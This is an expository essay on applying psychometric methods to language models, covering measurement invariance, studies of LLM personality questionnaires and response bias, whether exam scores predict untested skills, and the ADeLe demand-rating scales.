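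A violation requires that test-takers from different groups score differently despite having the same trait level. A difference in average scores isn't enough, since one group may have more of the trait. De Jong's politics item presumably met this requirement, because German teenagers would do better on it than Dutch students who understood German equally well.

In this invented example, two items each have a discrimination of 1. Item A asks which is larger, 9.12 or 9.9. People find this simple, but *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions that it can confuse language models. Item B asks for the meaning of a rare legal term.

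| Item | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models | People at θ = 0 who succeed | Models at θ = 0 that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: comparing decimals | −1 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| B: rare legal term | 1 | −1 | 27% | 73% |

A person and a model at θ = 0 both have an expected total of 1 out of 2, so comparing their totals would not reveal the problem. On a test with ten items like B and none like A, the person's expected score would be 2.7 and the model's 7.3.

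The table takes the trait levels as given, but a tester sees only the success rates, which fit other explanations equally well. The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so item A could be equally hard for both groups, with a difficulty of −1. Then the models are at θ = −2, and item B is four units easier for them than for people. Or item B could be equally hard for both groups. Then the models are at θ = 2, and item A is four units harder for them than for people. The tester can tell from the data that something differs between the groups, but not whether the models are better or worse than the people.

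Testers usually get around this with *anchor items*, which they assume work the same way in both groups. The assumption is often reasonable for most items when both groups are human, but testers comparing people with models would have to justify it for each anchor item.

Researchers usually model a graded questionnaire answer X as a linear function of the trait θ, X = α + λθ + ε, where ε is noise. If people and language models share the same loadings λ, the trait affects their answers equally strongly. Comparing the groups' averages also requires equal intercepts α. If language models' intercepts were half a point higher on every extraversion item, they would look more extraverted than people with the same trait level.

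### Reliable trait scores in some models

Most personality studies of language models use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The test-taker rates statements such as "I am the life of the party", typically from 1 to 5. Forward-keyed statements describe a high level of the trait and reverse-keyed ones a low level, so the scorer flips the reverse-keyed ratings before averaging.

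In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case that language models' scores on personality questionnaires can be reliable and valid. They gave 18 models two questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. To get enough variation for the statistics, they combined 50 short biographies with five wordings of the instructions and five answer formats. They treated each of the resulting 1,250 prompts per model as a separate respondent.

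They then correlated the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait, and compared this with the correlations between different traits, ignoring signs. These are averages over the five traits for some of the models:

| Model | Correlation for the same trait | Lead over correlations for different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, without instruction tuning | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
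| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Serapio-García and colleagues required a lead of at least 0.40, which five of the 18 models reached. Every model without instruction tuning failed. In the better models, scores also correlated with scores on other questionnaires much as they do in people. For example, agreeable respondents reported less aggression. When the prompt described a character with adjectives such as "talkative" or "extremely anxious", the scores in 11 of 12 models closely followed the level requested.

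These results come from comparing different prompts given to the same model. An actor who played 1,250 characters consistently would produce similar statistics, which would be evidence of his acting skill but not much evidence of his own personality. Serapio-García and colleagues call the measured personality "synthetic", which seems right. Their method can be used to check whether a model will play a cheerful assistant when told to, but finding out whether GPT-4o is more agreeable than another model requires a different comparison.

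*MindShift* (2025) has the same limitation. It gave the MMPI, a clinical questionnaire, to versions of Qwen-2 and Llama-3 after prompts meant to raise or lower particular scores. In large instruction-tuned models, the scores moved in the intended direction in 95% to 100% of cases, and the paper concludes that the MMPI is a valid tool for measuring models' personality. The result is good evidence that the models connect the items with the descriptions in the prompt, but it doesn't show what the scores mean when the prompt doesn't describe a person.

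### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without assigning them a biography. More than a million people had answered the same questionnaire online. The researchers flipped the ratings on reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average for those items from the average for forward-keyed ones. The difference should be about 0 for someone who responds to the content and would be 4 for someone who fully agrees with every item.

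The models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. On a measure of this tendency, people averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4's score was within the human range, though higher than 89% of people's.

Sühr and colleagues then gave the models 100 different personas and a newer questionnaire, the BFI-2, whose 60 items form five clear groups in human data. No model's answers formed those groups. They also fitted the human factor structure to the answers and measured the fit with an index on which 0.95 is acceptable. For a structure with just five traits, GPT-4 reached at most 0.58, but people reached only 0.71 on a similar questionnaire, so this comparison is weak evidence against the models. The stronger evidence is that splitting each trait into its three facets raised the human fit to 0.90, while no model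 got above 0.61. However, 100 personas is a small sample for analysing 60 items and would make even a real structure harder to detect.

GPT-4's answers had a higher reliability coefficient (Cronbach's α) than people's answers, 0.92 compared with 0.87. But the coefficient is meaningful only if the questionnaire's assumed structure fits the answers, and it didn't fit GPT-4's. An evaluator who checked only reliability would have concluded that the questionnaire worked better on GPT-4 than on people.

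The studies by Serapio-García and by Sühr conflict less than their titles suggest. If GPT-4o's scores for the same trait correlate at 0.90, which is 0.48 above the average for different traits, then different traits correlate at about 0.42 on average, in absolute value. In people, the five traits are only weakly related. A persona's scores can therefore agree well across questionnaires even when the traits are not clearly distinct, which is roughly what Sühr and colleagues found.

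### Most differences between models come from response bias

More recent evidence comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They tested 56 models in their default state, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and treated each model as one respondent. Each respondent has a trait level θ and a response bias b, a tendency towards one end of the answer scale whatever the item says. With m as the midpoint of the scale, the expected averages before any flipping are

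forward-keyed items: θ + b

reverse-keyed items: 2m − θ + b

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent who averages 4 on forward-keyed items and 2 on reverse-keyed items has θ = 4 and no bias. A respondent who averages 4 on both kinds of item has θ = 3 and a bias of 1.

If the trait and the bias are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. The correlation between the averages is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. For the Big Five, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 in 20,993 people, and between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models. Meyer and colleagues calculate from these correlations that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the systematic differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people.

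Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so general sycophancy doesn't explain the bias. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations stayed positive when these were excluded. The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness they matched the median person. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but the problem may be shrinking.

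The same equations show how a questionnaire can look reliable without measuring a trait. After the answers to reverse-keyed items are flipped, the covariance between two items is the variance of the trait θ plus the variance of the bias b if they are keyed in the same direction, and the variance of θ minus the variance of b if they are keyed in opposite directions. When half the items are reverse-keyed, the bias roughly cancels out and only the trait can make the items correlate overall. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks on personality and risk-taking, the average correlation between items in the models' answers was 0.61 where nearly all the items were keyed in the same direction, and close to zero where the keying was balanced.

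These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't rule out that models have personalities. If every model were equally conscientious, bias would account for all the differences even though each model had the trait. However, the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale, where a respondent who ignores the content would also score. For example, answering 4 to every item on a balanced questionnaire gives a score of (4 + 2)/2 = 3. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* adds that human averages are often close to the midpoint too, so a "human-like" average score provides almost no evidence.

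Meyer and colleagues and Serapio-García and colleagues could both be right, because Meyer and colleagues compare models with each other, while Serapio-García and colleagues compare prompts within a model. The newer study, by Meyer and colleagues, is more relevant to how a model normally behaves, and its results are evidence against the questionnaires' validity. An evaluator could check further by comparing a model's default scores with its behavior in ordinary conversations.

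### What a passing score says about other skills

A bar exam tests only part of what a lawyer does, and examiners assume that people who pass also have the other abilities the job requires. That assumption may not hold for a language model, so its correct answers may show only that it can answer bar exam questions.

People who do well on a professional exam usually also have related skills that the exam doesn't test. The study and practice that teach someone the law also teach them to read a contract and to look up a case before citing it. Examiners can therefore leave out skills that nearly every good candidate has. A bar exam, for example, doesn't test whether candidates invent court decisions. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* recounts that a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. This doesn't prove that the lawyers trusted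 the system because of exam scores, but it illustrates a failure that an exam for people has little reason to test for.

Predicting an untested skill from an exam score requires the correlation between them, ρ. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, the best linear prediction of the skill is ρ times the exam score. A candidate two standard deviations above average on the exam should be 1.4 above average on the other skill if ρ = 0.7, but only 0.4 if ρ = 0.2. As with the politics item, ρ depends on the population that takes the test, so a value from human candidates can't be applied to models. Even if ρ were the same, a model with an average exam score could still be far worse than the average candidate at the untested skill.

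We can expect the link to be weaker in models for several reasons. A model may have seen past papers in training, and it can hold far more legal text than any student despite never having practised law. Developers can also train for the exam itself. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes an extreme version, in which programmers worked out how to solve the puzzles in human intelligence tests and wrote the solution into a program, as Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY. The program's high score is evidence of the programmer's reasoning rather than its own.

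Training for one subject can also distort comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose a developer trains a model further on legal texts, and its accuracy rises by 10 percentage points in law but drops by 50 in chemistry. The model gains about 176 correct answers and loses about 152, so its overall score goes up, though few people would say it had become more intelligent.

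Exam results are still some evidence of wider ability, because models' scores in different subjects tend to rise together, as the work on a general factor found. A model that passes a hard exam is therefore probably better at many other things than one that fails. To measure how much better, someone could give a few dozen models both the bar exam and ordinary legal work, such as checking the citations in a brief, and calculate the correlation. Without such data, a score like GPT-4o's 85.7% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, is weak evidence of whether the model is ready for use with patients. Zhuang and colleagues use this score to make the same point.

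### Borrowed methods and borrowed questions

*AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* recommends using human testing methods, while *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* objects to using human test questions. Despite their titles, the two papers mostly don't contradict each other.

Zhuang and colleagues want evaluators to use item response theory and adaptive testing. They would calibrate the items on models rather than people, since an item's properties often depend on who takes the test. They expect the methods to transfer because similar architectures, training methods and data give models regularities of their own. They also allow that AI may eventually need a separate "Machine Psychometrics".

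Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, also recommend psychometric methods but warn against reusing questions written for people. Their example is processing speed, which psychologists treat as a sign of intelligence in people. Small models usually run faster than large ones, but that doesn't make them more intelligent. They expect evaluators will have to redefine some constructs for AI and write new tests to measure them.

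*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* takes nearly all its tools from psychometrics, including factor analysis and tests of invariance. In the earlier paper, Sühr and colleagues accept that human tests could be informative in areas where models behave enough like people, if this is shown case by case. That position seems better than the later paper's, which calls giving human tests to models an "ontological error". Whether an item works the same way in people and models is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a personality questionnaire and an arithmetic test.

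Some disagreement remains. Zhuang and colleagues suggest adapting attitude scales for models, and their sample item asks a model to rate the statement that it takes pride in improving and becoming more helpful. A scale made only of such statements would have the same problem that Meyer and colleagues found. The two sides also differ on whether AI models form a population stable enough to calibrate a test on. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* lists this as an open problem, partly because new models replace old ones so quickly. It is also unclear whether one model counts as an individual or as a population from which each prompt draws a member.

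### Rating what each question demands

One way to avoid choosing a population is to describe the items by their content. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with examples at every level. For example, a classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It may get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

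GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks to produce ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). On a sample that five people also rated, GPT-4o's ratings correlated 0.86 on average with the level the people agreed on. Rating questions this way does on a large scale what de Jong did when he listened to his recordings again. It also shows where a test's label is too narrow. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

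Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by taking the questions on which no other demand is rated higher, plotting the success rate against the rating, and finding the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science, this level is 4.3. The estimate uses no other model's results. Adding many more level-5 questions would lower the model's percentage correct but leave the 4.3 almost unchanged. But a question rated 4 for science may also be rated 4 for reasoning, so the model could fail it because it lacks either ability.

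They then tested whether the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a predictor based on the words in the question and with a language model trained to predict success from the full text. These are the average AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

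| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Words in the question | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the ratings' AUC fell to 0.75, and that of the other two methods fell much more. The predicted chances of success were off by about one percentage point on average for familiar tasks and four for new benchmarks. This accuracy is impressive for a method that uses 19 numbers per question. The trained language model needed 300 hours of computing for each model it predicted, while the ratings needed four seconds once GPT-4o had rated the questions.

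All three methods predicted GPT-4o's results best, including the two that don't use its ratings of how hard the questions are. So the ratings' success in predicting GPT-4o's results doesn't necessarily mean that it simply rated how hard it found the questions itself.

The predictions are strong evidence that the ratings capture difficulty, but weaker evidence that they separate 18 abilities. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as all of them, and some scales are closely related, with two correlations above 0.8. The battery is also becoming too easy. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, already solved 84% of the questions, and few were hard enough to show the limits of its abilities.

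Content ratings don't guarantee measurement invariance either. The rubrics describe demands in terms that people understand, and a person would give a low demand rating to comparing 9.12 and 9.9, even though some models fail at it. Researchers could look for such items by having people answer a sample of the ADeLe questions too. If two questions have the same ratings and people find them equally hard, but most models solve one and fail the other, the rubrics are missing something that affects models' performance.
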